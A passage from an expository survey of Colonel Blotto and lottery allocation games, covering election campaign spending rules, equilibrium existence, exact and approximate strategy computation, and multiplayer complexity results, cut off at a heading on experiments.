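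How much a leader can gain depends on its budget. Since A earns at least its budget share in the simultaneous game, committing can multiply its payoff by at most (X + Y)/X, or 1.67 in the running example. The example Liu and colleagues give does not support their conclusion that a leader with a very small budget can gain infinitely more than in the simultaneous game. In that example, A has a tiny budget ε against B's 1. A values the battlefields at ε and 1, while B values the first at far less than ε and the second at 1. A's simultaneous payoff is at least about ε. By committing, A can win at most ε from the first battlefield and about ε from the second, because B can ignore the first and hold A to its budget share on the second. So committing can at most roughly double A's payoff.

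Committing to an allocation can bring very large gains in games with several equilibria. Suppose A has 1 unit and values both battlefields at 1, while B has 100 units and values them at 0.00001 and 1. In one equilibrium, A puts almost its whole unit on the first battlefield, B spends 49 units there, and A earns 0.02. If A commits 0.12 to the first and 0.88 to the second, B spends nothing on the first and A earns 1.009. But the game has two other equilibria in which A earns about 1 without committing, so the gain depends on which equilibrium would otherwise have occurred.

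## Election campaigns: voters inside states and majorities of seats

Election campaigns differ from Friedman's assumptions in two ways. Under the lottery rule, a candidate with 51 percent of the spending in a state wins it 51 percent of the time. In a real election, that candidate may persuade 51 percent of the undecided voters, which in a large state almost guarantees victory. A presidential candidate also needs only a majority of the electoral votes, and any beyond that are worth nothing. Both differences can lead candidates to spend disproportionately more in large states.

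### Winning a state voter by voter

In American presidential elections, almost every state gives all its electoral votes to the candidate with the most popular votes there. Brams and Davis (1974), in *The 3/2's Rule in Presidential Campaigning*, asked how this rule affects two candidates who each want to win as many electoral votes as possible on average.

State i has v_i electoral votes and n_i uncommitted voters, and its committed voters split evenly. Each uncommitted voter independently chooses candidate A with probability p_i = x_i/(x_i + y_i), A's share of the spending there. If p_i is 0.51, A wins the state with probability 0.58 when n_i is 100, 0.66 when n_i is 400 and 0.98 when n_i is 10,000.

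A slightly higher p_i changes the result only if it wins over a voter when the others are evenly split. An even split has a probability of about √(2/(πn_i)). Any of the n_i voters could be the one who tips the result, so A's chance of winning the state rises at the rate n_i √(2/(πn_i)), or √(2n_i/π), per unit of p_i. If the candidates spend the same amount in the state, p_i itself rises at the rate 1/(4x_i) per unit of money. The next unit therefore earns

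v_i √(2n_i/π)/(4x_i)

expected electoral votes. Equal rates across states require x_i to be proportional to v_i √n_i. If the number of uncommitted voters is proportional to the number of electoral votes, spending goes as v_i to the power 3/2.

Under this rule, a state four times as large gets eight times the money, or twice as much per voter. If each candidate has 50 units and the states are worth 5, 3 and 2, both would spend about (29.1, 13.5, 7.4) instead of the proportional (25, 15, 10). Brams and Davis calculated that the rule makes voters in the largest American states up to three times as attractive to candidates as voters in the smallest. Under a direct national vote, A's expected vote is the sum of n_i p_i. This is Friedman's game, so spending would be proportional to the number of voters.

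Morales and Thraves (2020), in *On the Resource Allocation for Political Campaigns*, give the exponent as 2/3. This reverses the result, because an exponent below 1 would favour the small states.

### Why the 3/2 rule is not an equilibrium

The derivation shows only that neither candidate can gain from a very small change. Brams and Davis acknowledged in a footnote that their solution is stable against small deviations but "globally unstable".

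The instability comes from the size of the electorate. Near equal spending, a state with n_i voters behaves like a battlefield with a return exponent of √(2n_i/π), which is about 80 for 10,000 voters. When budgets are equal, an equilibrium is guaranteed for exponents up to 2, but a state with only seven independent voters has an exponent above 2.

Suppose the three states have only 500, 300 and 200 uncommitted voters and A follows the 3/2 rule. If B does the same, B expects 5 electoral votes. If B instead spends nothing in the smallest state and moves the 7.4 units it would have spent there to the other two, it outspends A in those two by 17 percent and expects about 7.6 electoral votes.

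*Electing the President*, a set of teaching notes on the mathematics of elections, recommends proportional spending in a popular-vote contest and calls it optimal whether or not the opponent also spends proportionally. That claim is too strong, because the square-root reply earns more against an opponent who does not.

### The dispute of 1975

Brams and Davis had found that the 3/2 rule matched the appearances of presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the four campaigns from 1960 to 1972 well. Colantoni, Levesque and Ordeshook (1975) first challenged this evidence in *Campaign Resource Allocations Under the Electoral College*. They argued that large states also tend to have closer races, and that much of the apparent support for the rule came from candidates going where the race was close.

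Part of the evidence also depended on how they treated states that a candidate never visited. Their method used logarithms, so they had to replace each zero with a small number. For the Democrats in 1972, the estimated exponent was 1.72 with 0.1 in place of zero and 1.24 with 0.5.

Colantoni and colleagues still found some bias towards large states after allowing for closeness, at least in the competitive elections of 1960 and 1968. They attributed it to candidates skipping some states entirely and revising their plans during the campaign. When they split the campaigns into the first five weeks and the last three, the estimated exponents lay between 0.76 and 1.22, except for Lyndon Johnson's 0.39 in 1964, the only one that differed significantly from 1. This supports a proportional rule that candidates apply afresh at each stage, but the split relies on an assumption about unvisited states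 that Colantoni and colleagues called tenuous.

In a 1975 *Comment* on the article, Brams and Davis replied that elections in large states are already closer in their model. Even if committed voters split evenly everywhere, the winner's margin is a smaller fraction of the vote in a large state, because individual choices average out. Adjusting for closeness therefore removes part of the effect that the rule predicts. They admitted that adding states that lean towards one party would mean giving up the model's simple result, and they kept the rule.

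Colantoni and colleagues raised a stronger objection in their *Rejoinder to "Comment" by S. J. Brams and M. D. Davis*. If the budgets differ, the 3/2 allocation is usually not even a local equilibrium. With about 10,000 uncommitted voters in each state, it is one only if the ratio of the budgets lies between 0.9998 and 1.0002. Outside this range, the poorer candidate gains by shifting a little money between states.

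Even with equal budgets, a candidate can gain by moving money from a small state to a larger one. Colantoni and colleagues considered a candidate who raises spending in Missouri by 1 percent and takes the money from Vermont. Missouri then had 12 electoral votes and Vermont 3, so 1 percent of Missouri's money was 8 percent of Vermont's. If Vermont has 1,000 uncommitted voters, the candidate gains more than they lose even if Missouri has as few as 4,000. In that case, they gain about 1.5 expected electoral votes in Missouri and lose about 1.2 in Vermont.

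The rule is less fragile if only a few voters are uncommitted, but then the model cannot produce realistic winning margins. In most states the margin was at least 5 percent of the vote. If 10,000 of a million voters decide by tossing fair coins and the rest split evenly, the typical margin is about 100 votes, or 0.01 percent. If all million tossed coins, it would still be only about 0.1 percent. Colantoni and colleagues were right about the theory, because the 3/2 allocation is not an equilibrium for electorates of realistic size.

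### When voters move together

The square root in the 3/2 rule depends on voters deciding independently. A scandal or a local recession moves many voters at once, and this common swing does not average out as the state grows.

Suppose that a tenth of a state's voters are uncommitted, and that a statewide swing shifts each candidate's vote share by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. At equal spending, the state behaves like a battlefield with a return exponent of about 2, whether it has a hundred thousand voters or ten million. If this holds in every state, spending is again proportional to electoral votes. An exponent near 2 is close to the range in which the proportional allocation is a true equilibrium.

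The model of Morales and Thraves has this feature. They draw each candidate's vote share in a state from a probability distribution whose spread does not depend on the number of voters, and a separate parameter sets the amount of noise. In their numerical experiments, where candidates maximize the chance of winning the presidency, noisy elections tended to have equilibria in which each candidate chose a single allocation. With little noise, their search usually ended at allocations that were stable only against small changes. They then looked for mixed strategies on a grid of possible allocations.

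In the limit of extreme noise, their model becomes the lottery rule. Morales and Thraves also state that if electoral votes are proportional to voters, maximizing expected electoral votes is the same game as maximizing expected popular votes, but this is true only in that limit. At one moderate noise level, for example, a candidate who expects two thirds of a state's vote wins the state 75 percent of the time.

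### Head starts in a national vote

In Morales and Thraves's model of a direct national vote, each candidate has a head start in each region and maximizes their share of the votes cast for the two candidates. If no one abstains and both candidates spend something in every region, the equilibrium has a closed form in which each candidate's spending in a region plus their head start there is proportional to the region's number of voters. This is Friedman's solution with each candidate's head starts added to their budget.

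Suppose the regions have 5, 3 and 2 million voters, each candidate has 50 units, and A has a head start of 10 units in the second region. Counting the head start, A has 60 units and divides them (30, 18, 12), so A spends (30, 8, 12). B spends (25, 15, 10). A gets 60/110, or 54.5 percent, of the vote in every region.

A therefore spends least, relative to population, where it is already popular. If A's head start exceeded about 21.4 units, A would spend nothing in that region, and the closed form would apply only to the other regions. Morales and Thraves prove that a unique equilibrium still exists, but finding it requires a numerical method. In their experiments, polarization led candidates in a national vote to concentrate on large regions that leaned against them, while under the Electoral College they concentrated on swing states.

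### Needing a majority

Suppose the lottery rule again applies within each battlefield, but each player now maximizes the chance of winning more than half of the total value. Let D_i be the probability that battlefield i is decisive, meaning that, given the results elsewhere, whoever wins it wins the majority. A's chance of a majority then rises at the rate D_i y_i/(x_i + y_i)² per unit A spends there, and B's at the rate D_i x_i/(x_i + y_i)² per unit B spends there.

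These are Friedman's marginal conditions with D_i in place of v_i. As before, they imply that x_i/y_i equals X/Y on every battlefield and that spending is proportional to D_i. Unlike v_i, D_i depends on the chances of winning the other battlefields. In equilibrium all these chances equal X/(X + Y), so D_i can be calculated directly from the values and the budgets.

When budgets are equal, each player wins each battlefield with probability 1/2, so every combination of results is equally likely and D_i can be found by counting. A battlefield is pivotal in a winning set if the set would lose its majority without it. The Banzhaf index of a battlefield is the number of winning sets in which it is pivotal, divided by the sum of these numbers over all battlefields.

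The values 5, 3 and 2 allow a 5–5 tie, which the standard theorems exclude, so this example uses 4, 3 and 2. Any two of these battlefields make a majority, so the one worth 2 is as useful as the one worth 4. Each is pivotal in two of the four winning sets, {4, 3}, {4, 2}, {3, 2} and {4, 3, 2}, so each has an index of 1/3. A has 60 units and spends 20 on each battlefield, while B has 40 and spends 13.3 on each. A then wins a majority with probability 0.648. If A instead spent in proportion to value and B still split its units evenly, this probability would fall to 0.633.

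Lake (1979), in *A New Campaign Resource Allocation Model*, showed that with equal budgets it is locally optimal to spend in each state in proportion to the total Banzhaf power of its voters. This measure combines the two departures, because a voter matters when the rest of the state splits evenly and the state is decisive. The probability of an even split is proportional to 1/√n_i and the probability that the state is decisive is D_i, so the state's n_i voters together attract spending in proportion to D_i √n_i. In the Electoral College this favours large states.

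Almost all of that advantage comes from the square root. When there are many states and none dominates, D_i is nearly proportional to v_i. For example, if one state is worth 3 and four others are worth 1 each, candidates with equal budgets spend 7 times as much on the large state as on each small one. With forty small states, they spend 3.2 times as much, which is close to the 3-to-1 ratio of values.

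### Unequal budgets

Duffy and Matros extended Lake's result to unequal budgets. Their formula is equivalent to both sides spending in proportion to D_i, with A winning each battlefield with probability X/(X + Y). They prove that if a pure-strategy equilibrium exists, it is unique and has this form.

Their example has battlefields worth 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so a player needs at least 4 of the 7 points. The large battlefield is decisive unless one player wins all four small ones. It is pivotal in 14 winning sets and each small one in 2, which gives Banzhaf indices of 7/11 and 1/11. At unequal budgets, the share of spending on the large battlefield is

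(2X² + 3XY + 2Y²)/(4X² + 3XY + 4Y²).

| Budgets | Large battlefield decisive | Each small one decisive | Share spent on the large one | Share spent on each small one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 7/11 = 63.6% | 9.1% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.790 | 0.123 | 8/13 = 61.5% | 9.6% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.317 | 0.069 | 53.5% | 11.6% |

The richer player is more likely to win all four small battlefields, which makes the large one less important. But the large battlefield's share of spending never falls below half, whereas spending in proportion to value would give it only 3/7, or 42.9 percent. Spending by the Banzhaf index divides the budget very differently from spending in proportion to value, but the choice has little effect on who wins. If each player has 70 units, A spends in proportion to value and B follows the Banzhaf index, B wins a majority about 52 percent of the time.

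With up to four battlefields, each one's share of spending does not depend on the budgets, so the Banzhaf index gives the shares at any budget ratio. With two battlefields of different value, the more valuable one decides the outcome and gets all the money. With three, each gets a third unless one is worth more than the other two together. With four battlefields worth 5, 3, 2 and 1, the first gets half the budget and the others get a sixth each. If they are worth 4, 3, 3 and 1, the first three get a third each and the last gets nothing.

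Duffy and Matros prove that these allocations are an equilibrium for two battlefields at any budgets, for three if neither budget is more than three times the other, and for four if the ratio of the budgets lies between 9/11 and 11/9. These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. The limit for three battlefields comes from testing curvature in every direction, including spending more on all three at once, which a fixed budget rules out.

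The narrower range for four battlefields also comes from an error. The published second derivatives give every pair of battlefields the same interaction, but at the equilibrium two small battlefields do not interact. With the correct derivatives, the same test allows ratios from 1/3 to 3.

Kim and Kim (2019) proved in *Existence of a unique Nash equilibrium for an asymmetric lottery Blotto game* that the majority game has a unique equilibrium for any number of battlefields. The candidate share of 8/13 in the example is therefore the equilibrium share when the budgets are 2 to 1.

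### Close races and safe seats

Real parties start with advantages in some places, so their plans can depend on whether they maximize their expected number of seats or their chance of a majority. Snyder (1989) compared these two aims in *Election Goals and the Allocation of Campaign Resources* and found that they can lead to qualitatively different behaviour.

Suppose parties A and B have equal budgets and compete for three seats, and A has a fourfold local advantage in two of them. A's probability p_i of winning is 0.8 in each of these strongholds and 0.5 in the third seat. If both parties want as many seats as possible, they spend in proportion to p_i(1 − p_i), or 28 percent of their budgets on each stronghold and 44 percent on the even seat. If they want a majority, they spend in proportion to D_i p_i(1 − p_i), where D_i is the probability that seat i is decisive. The even seat is decisive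 only when the parties split the strongholds, which has probability 0.32, while each stronghold is decisive with probability 0.5. The weights are then all 0.08, so both parties spend a third of their money on each seat. B needs at least one stronghold for a majority, so neither party can treat the strongholds as settled.

The product of decisiveness and closeness also appears in research on real campaigns. In *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections*, Strömberg recommends spending more in states that are both likely to be decisive in the Electoral College and very close. Strömberg calculated the recommended allocations from state opinion polls taken in September of the election year and found that they closely resembled what campaigns actually did.

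### Majorities won in sequence

When battles take place one after another, players who need to win a majority do not always adjust their spending to earlier results. Anbarci and colleagues report a result by Klumpp, Konrad and Solomon for two players who contest an odd number of identical battlefields and need to win most of them. In every subgame perfect equilibrium, the players divide their budgets evenly across the battlefields, as they would if all the battles took place at once.

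Unequal values can change this. Suppose three battlefields worth 1 point each are followed by one worth 2, and a player needs 3 points to win. If each player has won one of the first two battles, whoever takes the last battlefield wins the game, so neither player should spend anything on the third. If one player has won both, that player needs only one of the remaining two battlefields and the opponent needs both. The two are then equally important, and each player splits the remaining money evenly between them.

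## When the larger allocation wins outright

When the larger allocation wins a battlefield outright, an opponent who can predict a proportional split can beat it, so players usually have to randomise. If the budgets are not too unequal and no battlefield is too valuable, there is still an equilibrium in which each side's average spending on every battlefield is proportional to the battlefield's value.

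The formulas are simplest if the values sum to 1, the stronger player A has a budget of 1, and the weaker player B has a budget of b ≤ 1. In the running example, the values become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and budgets of 60 and 40 give b = 2/3.

### Budgets that bind only on average

The General Lotto game keeps the rule that the highest allocation wins each battlefield, but a player's total spending may vary from one random draw to the next, as long as its average does not exceed the budget. Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, trace the game to a 1981 paper by Bell and Cover on investment and to Roger Myerson's 1993 work on elections. Myerson let total spending vary because the hardest part of the Blotto problem was constructing random allocations that always add up to the same total.

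In equilibrium, A spends a random amount on battlefield i, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2v_i. B does the same with probability b and otherwise spends nothing there. A's average is v_i and B's is b·v_i, both proportional to value. With budgets of 60 and 40, A's amounts on the three battlefields range up to 60, 36 and 24, with averages of 30, 18 and 12. B contests each battlefield two thirds of the time, drawing from the same ranges, and averages 20, 12 and 8. In Friedman's equilibrium, each side spends exactly these averages.

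Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, give a short proof that neither side can do better. Suppose B spends y_i on battlefield i. A's amount is uniform up to 2v_i, so B wins with probability y_i/(2v_i), or for certain if y_i is larger than 2v_i. B therefore earns at most

v_i · y_i/(2v_i) = y_i/2.

Every unit earns at most half a point wherever B spends it, so B's total is at most b/2. Now suppose A spends x_i. B has left the battlefield empty with probability 1 − b, so A earns at most

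v_i(1 − b) + b·x_i/2.

Summing over the battlefields, with total spending of 1, gives at most 1 − b + b/2 = 1 − b/2. The two upper limits add up to 1, the total value of the battlefields. So when both sides play the distributions above, each earns exactly its limit, and neither can gain by changing its distribution.

When the larger allocation wins outright, the weaker side, B, gets b/2 of the total value, where b is its budget as a fraction of A's. Under the lottery rule, where chance plays a larger part, B gets b/(1 + b), which is more unless the budgets are equal, when both shares are one half. If the budgets are split 60 to 40, B gets 33 percent instead of the 40 percent it would get under the lottery rule. With a fifth of A's budget, it gets 10 percent instead of 17.

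### Meeting the budget on every draw

In a Blotto game, a player's total spending must stay within the budget on every draw. The proof above uses only the distribution of spending on each battlefield, so it still applies if a player can draw the amounts jointly without ever exceeding the budget. B's total averages b, so it would then have to equal b on every draw. Independent draws cannot achieve this, because their total varies.

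One obstacle is easy to see. B's amount on battlefield i can be as large as 2v_i, which is impossible if 2v_i exceeds b. Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic (2022), in *An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings*, prove that this is the only obstacle. Both sides can turn their General Lotto distributions into valid allocations exactly when

the largest v_i is at most b/2.

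The proof uses a more general result about several random amounts, each of which is zero with some probability and otherwise uniform between zero and its own upper limit. They can be drawn jointly so that their total is constant if and only if no upper limit exceeds the sum of their averages.

The running values just satisfy the condition when budgets are equal, because the largest is 0.5 and b/2 is also 0.5. A player with a budget of 1 draws one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and plays

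(u, 0.6(1 − u), 0.4(1 − u)).

The three amounts always add up to 1. The first is uniform on [0, 1], the second on [0, 0.6] and the third on [0, 0.4]. These upper limits equal the required 2v_i, so this is an exact equilibrium strategy. If each player has 50 units, a draw of u = 0.3 gives the allocation (15, 21, 14).

Sending everything to the first battlefield is also an equilibrium strategy here, but the random strategy does better against opponents who make mistakes. Against (0, 0.5, 0.5), the pure strategy earns 0.5 and the random strategy earns 0.55, because the opponent spends too much on the third battlefield.

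With budgets of 60 and 40, three battlefields of equal value also only just satisfy the condition. B abandons one battlefield at random, draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, and puts 40u and 40(1 − u) on the other two. A independently draws v uniformly between 0 and 1 and plays (40v, 40 − 80v, 40v + 20) if v is below one half, and (40v, 80 − 80v, 40v − 20) otherwise. A always spends 60, and each of its three amounts is uniform between 0 and 40. B wins a third of the total value on average.

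With many battlefields, a cruder method gives an approximate equilibrium. Vu and colleagues draw the amount for each battlefield independently from the General Lotto distributions, then scale all the amounts up or down to fit the budget. Under some conditions on the battlefields' values, the most a player could gain by deviating shrinks quickly as the number of battlefields grows.

### The running example at 60 to 40

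With b = 2/3, the condition fails in the running example because the largest value, 0.5, exceeds b/2 = 1/3. B's distribution on the first battlefield would go up to 60 units, but B has only 40. A can still play (60u, 36(1 − u), 24(1 − u)), which limits B to 3.33 of the 10 points.

But A can do better, because it wastes units whenever it spends much more than 40 on a battlefield. Suppose instead that A spends just over 40 on the first battlefield with probability q and otherwise a uniform amount between 0 and 40. Each of B's units there earns 5(1 − q)/40. For B's units to earn the same on the other two battlefields, A's amounts there must be uniform up to 24/(1 − q) and 16/(1 − q). A's average total is then

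20 + 20q + 20/(1 − q),

which must equal 60. This gives q² − 3q + 1 = 0, so q = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

| Value | A's spending | B's spending | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | just over 40 with probability 0.382, otherwise uniform up to 40 | nothing with probability 0.447, otherwise uniform up to 40 | 27.6 | 11.1 |
| 3 | uniform up to 38.8 | nothing with probability 0.106, otherwise uniform up to 38.8 | 19.4 | 17.4 |
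| 2 | uniform up to 25.9 | nothing with probability 0.106, otherwise uniform up to 25.9 | 12.9 | 11.6 |

Each of B's units now earns at most 0.0773 points, so B cannot get more than 3.09. Against B's distributions, A gets 2.76 points from the battlefields that B leaves empty and at most 0.0691 for each of its 60 units, for a total of at most 6.91. The two limits add up to 10, so each is the value of the game to that side.

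Both sides can meet their budgets on every draw. B's upper limits are at most 40 and its averages add up to 40, so the general result of Perchet and colleagues applies directly. For A, the result applies to the amounts by which A falls short of its upper limits. The averages of these shortfalls add up to 44.7, and no shortfall can exceed 40.

Average spending is no longer proportional to value. B leaves the most valuable battlefield empty almost half the time and spends more on the battlefield worth 3 than on the one worth 5. The same method solves some, but not all, other games in which only one battlefield breaks the condition. With values of 6, 2 and 2 and budgets of 100 and 90, the method would require B to contest the two smaller battlefields with a probability above 1. It would give B 4.28 points, but A can limit B to 4 by spending its whole budget on the battlefield worth 6.

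When ties split the value, A needs to spend just over 40. If it spent exactly 40, B could send everything to the first battlefield, tie 38 percent of the time and earn 4.05. With this strategy, A can get as close to 6.91 as it likes but does not reach it exactly. If ties went to A, exactly 40 would be enough. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* makes the same point about ties when budgets are very unequal.

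Ties also complicate the question of whether an equilibrium exists. Perchet and colleagues cite general theorems to show that every Blotto game has one. Bichler and Ghosh point out that the conditions of these theorems can fail when ties split the value. For two players with common values, they prove the slightly weaker result that the best payoffs the two sides can secure add up to the total. This guarantees that the players have strategies from which neither can gain more than a tiny amount by switching.

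### Which cases were solved, and when

Borel and Ville solved the game with three equal battlefields and equal budgets in 1938. In 1950, Gross and Wagner extended the solution to any number of equal battlefields, and Gross extended it to battlefields of unequal value. *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games* describes Gross's geometric method. A player sorts the battlefields into three groups whose total values can be the side lengths of a triangle, then picks a random point in the triangle's inscribed circle. The player multiplies the point's distance from each side by the length of that side. The three products always add up to twice the triangle's area, so they can serve as shares of a fixed budget. If the point is chosen in a suitable way, each distance is uniformly distributed, as the equilibrium requires. In a 2018 article, Thomas generalized the method to polygons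 with one side for each battlefield.

The case of unequal budgets took longer to solve. Gross and Wagner found an equilibrium for two battlefields with any budgets and values, and Macdonell and Mastronardi (2015) found all the other equilibria in *Waging simple wars*. With only two battlefields, whatever a player takes from one goes to the other, and the solution looks quite different. Suppose the two are equally valuable and b = 2/3. B can choose with equal probability among (0, 2/3), (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 0), and A among (1/4, 3/4), (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4). Whichever allocation B plays, one of A's three wins both battlefields and the other two win one each. B's share is therefore 1/3.

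If B's budget falls even slightly below 2/3, its share drops to 1/4. A can then guarantee winning both battlefields at least half the time with only two allocations, such as (0.333, 0.667) and the reverse. In general, if k is 1/(1 − b) rounded down to a whole number, B's share is (1 − 1/k)/2. B's share stays the same over a range of budgets and then jumps, whereas under the lottery rule it rises smoothly.

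Roberson solved the game for three or more equal battlefields and unequal budgets in 2006. With n battlefields, the weaker side, B, gets b/2 as long as b is at least 2/n, the coupling condition for equal values. Below 2/n, B does worse than in the General Lotto game because it cannot concentrate its budget any further. With ten battlefields and b = 0.15, it gets 6.7 percent of the value instead of 7.5 percent. If b is below 1/n, A can outspend B on every battlefield, and B gets nothing.

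Games with both unequal budgets and unequal battlefield values remained unsolved except in special cases. In 2014, Schwartz and colleagues solved games with enough battlefields of each value. Perchet and colleagues' result covers every game that meets the coupling condition.

### When the two sides' values differ

*Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, which Kovenock and Roberson published in final form in 2021, solves the General Lotto game for any values. Each player weighs a unit placed on one battlefield against what one more unit would earn that player elsewhere. The equilibrium depends on γ, the ratio of the two players' earnings from one more unit. If a battlefield's value ratio is above γ, A always contests it and B sometimes leaves it empty. If the ratio is below γ, the roles are reversed.

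If the two sides have the same values, only one γ fits both budgets. If their values differ, several may fit, and each gives an equilibrium with its own payoffs. In the paper's example the budgets are equal and each player's values sum to 1. A tenth of the battlefields are worth the same to both players. A values half of the others nine times as highly as B does, and B values the other half nine times as highly as A does. The game has five equilibria:

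| γ | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.926 | 0.538 |
| 0.57 | 0.865 | 0.762 |
| 1.00 | 0.820 | 0.820 |
| 1.76 | 0.762 | 0.865 |
| 6.24 | 0.538 | 0.926 |

Several equilibria remain when the budgets and values change slightly. They also carry over to the Blotto game if there are enough battlefields. When values differ, the coupling condition requires every battlefield's upper limit to be no greater than either budget. With 20 battlefields, the largest upper limit in any of the five equilibria is half of each player's budget. The game therefore behaves much like the lottery game with strongly opposed values, which can also have several equilibria.

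Players who value the battlefields differently can also have an equilibrium without randomising. Hortala-Vallve and Llorente-Saguer (2012), in *Pure strategy Nash equilibria in non-zero sum colonel Blotto games*, identify the payoffs for which a pure equilibrium exists. For example, suppose two players have equal budgets and two battlefields, which A values at 5 and 2 and B at 2 and 5. If each sends everything to its favourite, each earns 5. Neither can outspend the other on the other battlefield, and a player who moved its whole budget there would tie on both and earn only 3.5.

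### Computing a strategy

Perchet and colleagues' proof shows that a valid strategy exists within the coupling condition, but a player also needs a way to draw from it. Their algorithm reduces the problem to at most four random amounts and then approximates how these vary together on a grid. In November 2026, Bichler and Ghosh replaced the approximation with exact formulas. Each draw takes a number of steps proportional to n, which is about as fast as possible, since writing down an allocation already takes n steps. The procedure for B has three stages:

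1. Decide which battlefields to contest. Each battlefield starts with probability b. Take two whose probabilities are still strictly between 0 and 1, then raise one and lower the other so that B's average total spending stays the same. Stop when one of them reaches 0 or 1. Choose the direction at random, with odds that keep each battlefield's average probability at b. Repeat until at most one battlefield is undecided.
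2. Put the contested battlefields into at most three groups, so that the upper limits in each group add up to no more than B's budget. Each group needs only one random amount, which B splits among its battlefields in proportion to their upper limits.
3. Draw the remaining amounts, at most four, so that they add up to the budget. For three amounts, choose one of up to seven line segments, each made up of allocations that spend exactly the budget, and then a random point on it.

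With three equal battlefields and budgets of 60 and 40, the first stage always ends with two battlefields contested and one abandoned, and the last stage splits the 40 between the two contested battlefields as (40u, 40(1 − u)).

The method also works when the players value the battlefields differently, provided that some pair of Lagrange multipliers satisfies both the budget constraints and the coupling condition. Sorting the battlefields by the ratio of the players' values is a quick way to find all the candidate pairs. If no pair satisfies these conditions, the game may still have equilibria of another kind.

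When the coupling condition fails, Bichler and Ghosh's approximation scheme still works for any budgets and any common values. For a chosen error ε, it returns strategies such that neither player can gain more than ε of the total value by switching to another. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. No earlier method had this guarantee for every such game.

Because the game is constant-sum, the algorithm can solve for each player separately, looking for the strategy that minimizes the opponent's best payoff. Rounding each amount in a nearly optimal strategy down to one of about 1/ε levels, spaced evenly by probability, keeps the strategy within budget and changes any payoff by at most about ε, so a short list of amounts per battlefield is enough. The opponent only needs to match one of these amounts or exceed it slightly, which leaves finitely many replies to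 check.

These lists are still far too long to write out in full, so the algorithm builds a strategy over repeated rounds. In each round it solves a knapsack problem to pick a good allocation for each side within the budget, then gives more weight to the choices that would have done better. The final strategy picks at random from the allocations chosen in these rounds. To save time, the algorithm merges battlefields of very small value into about 1/ε representative ones before the first round.

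The bound on the computing time grows with 1/ε⁵. For three battlefields and an error of 1 percent, it is about 10¹¹ operations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The scheme settles the theoretical question, but a direct calculation like the one for the running example is more practical for small games.

### How a grid can mislead

Bichler and Ghosh show that approximating the game by letting players spend only whole units may give a result far from an equilibrium of the original game, however small the units. This is so even though the whole-unit game can be solved exactly, and fast algorithms for doing so exist when there are two players with common values.

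Their example has two battlefields of equal value and b = 2/3. If A has 30 units and B has 20, then in one equilibrium of the whole-unit game, B puts 0, 10 or 20 units on the first battlefield with equal probability. A puts 9, 11, 20 or 21 units there, with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6. Each side sends the rest to the second battlefield. B's share is 1/3, and B cannot raise it with any other whole-unit allocation.

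If B can split a unit, it can play (9.5, 10.5). It then wins the first battlefield when A puts 9 there, and the second when A puts 20 or 21 on the first. B loses both only when A puts 11 on the first, so its share rises to 5/12. This gain of 1/12 of the total value is the same with budgets of 300 and 200 units or 3 million and 2 million, because A's strategy always leaves a gap one unit wide.

A's strategy is at fault, since choosing among 7.5, 15 and 22.5 units with equal probability would have held B to 1/3. The solution of a whole-unit game therefore needs to be tested against replies that use fractions of a unit. Bichler and Ghosh's rule for replies provides such a test. On each battlefield, B matches or slightly exceeds one of the amounts that A uses there. This is possible if the chosen amounts add up to no more than B's budget, or to strictly less if B exceeds any of them. In the example,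 B exceeds 9 on the first battlefield and 10 on the second. These add up to 19, which is less than B's budget of 20, so the reply is possible. In whole units it would have needed 21.

In small games, one can test A's strategy against every allocation within B's budget. If none earns B more than its claimed payoff, A's strategy is sound. The same test with the roles reversed checks B's strategy.

### More than two players

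Boix-Adserà and colleagues solve several games with more than two players who have equal budgets and common values. Suppose three players with a budget of 1 each compete over three equal battlefields. Each player picks a random point on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 and spends the squares of its three coordinates, which add up to 1. Each player's amount on a battlefield is below x with probability √x, so both rivals' amounts are below x with probability x. An amount of x therefore earns x/3 on average, so every way of splitting the budget earns 1/3. This is the linear-payoff argument again, with a different distribution in place of the uniform one.

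Boix-Adserà and colleagues extend the method to any number of battlefields by rotating the sphere, as long as no battlefield holds more than a third of the total value. The values in the running example don't meet this condition, since the first battlefield holds half the total. For more than three players, the method requires that the battlefields can be divided into as many groups of equal value as there are players. In all these equilibria, average spending on each battlefield is proportional to its value, and drawing an allocation takes time proportional to the number of battlefields.

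If the players' values differ, computing an equilibrium becomes much harder. Two papers from autumn 2026 prove that the problem is PPAD-hard for games in whole units, meaning it is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary two-player game from its table of payoffs. No known algorithm does that efficiently for every game.

Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, prove hardness when the number of players can grow, even if each has only three units to spend. A player with three units has few possible allocations, so the difficulty comes from how the players interact. Finding a pure equilibrium is easy when each player has one unit. Bichler and Ghosh leave the two-unit case open and ask whether the problem stays hard for a fixed number of players.

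In *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026) prove that computing a Nash equilibrium is hard with just five players when tied players split the value. If every tied player receives the full value instead, an exact pure equilibrium is easy to compute for any number of players and any budgets. They also prove that the problem is hard with two players and two battlefields, but only when payoffs can rise in several steps with the amounts spent. That result does not cover the standard two-player game with differing values, in which a player either wins or loses each battlefield.

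## How people allocate in experiments

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people play as the theory predicts. We can't observe how much a general or an advertiser values each target, so an allocation that looks lopsided may match their private values. In an experiment, researchers set the budgets, the values and the odds, and pay subjects according to the results.

### Battlefields that stand out

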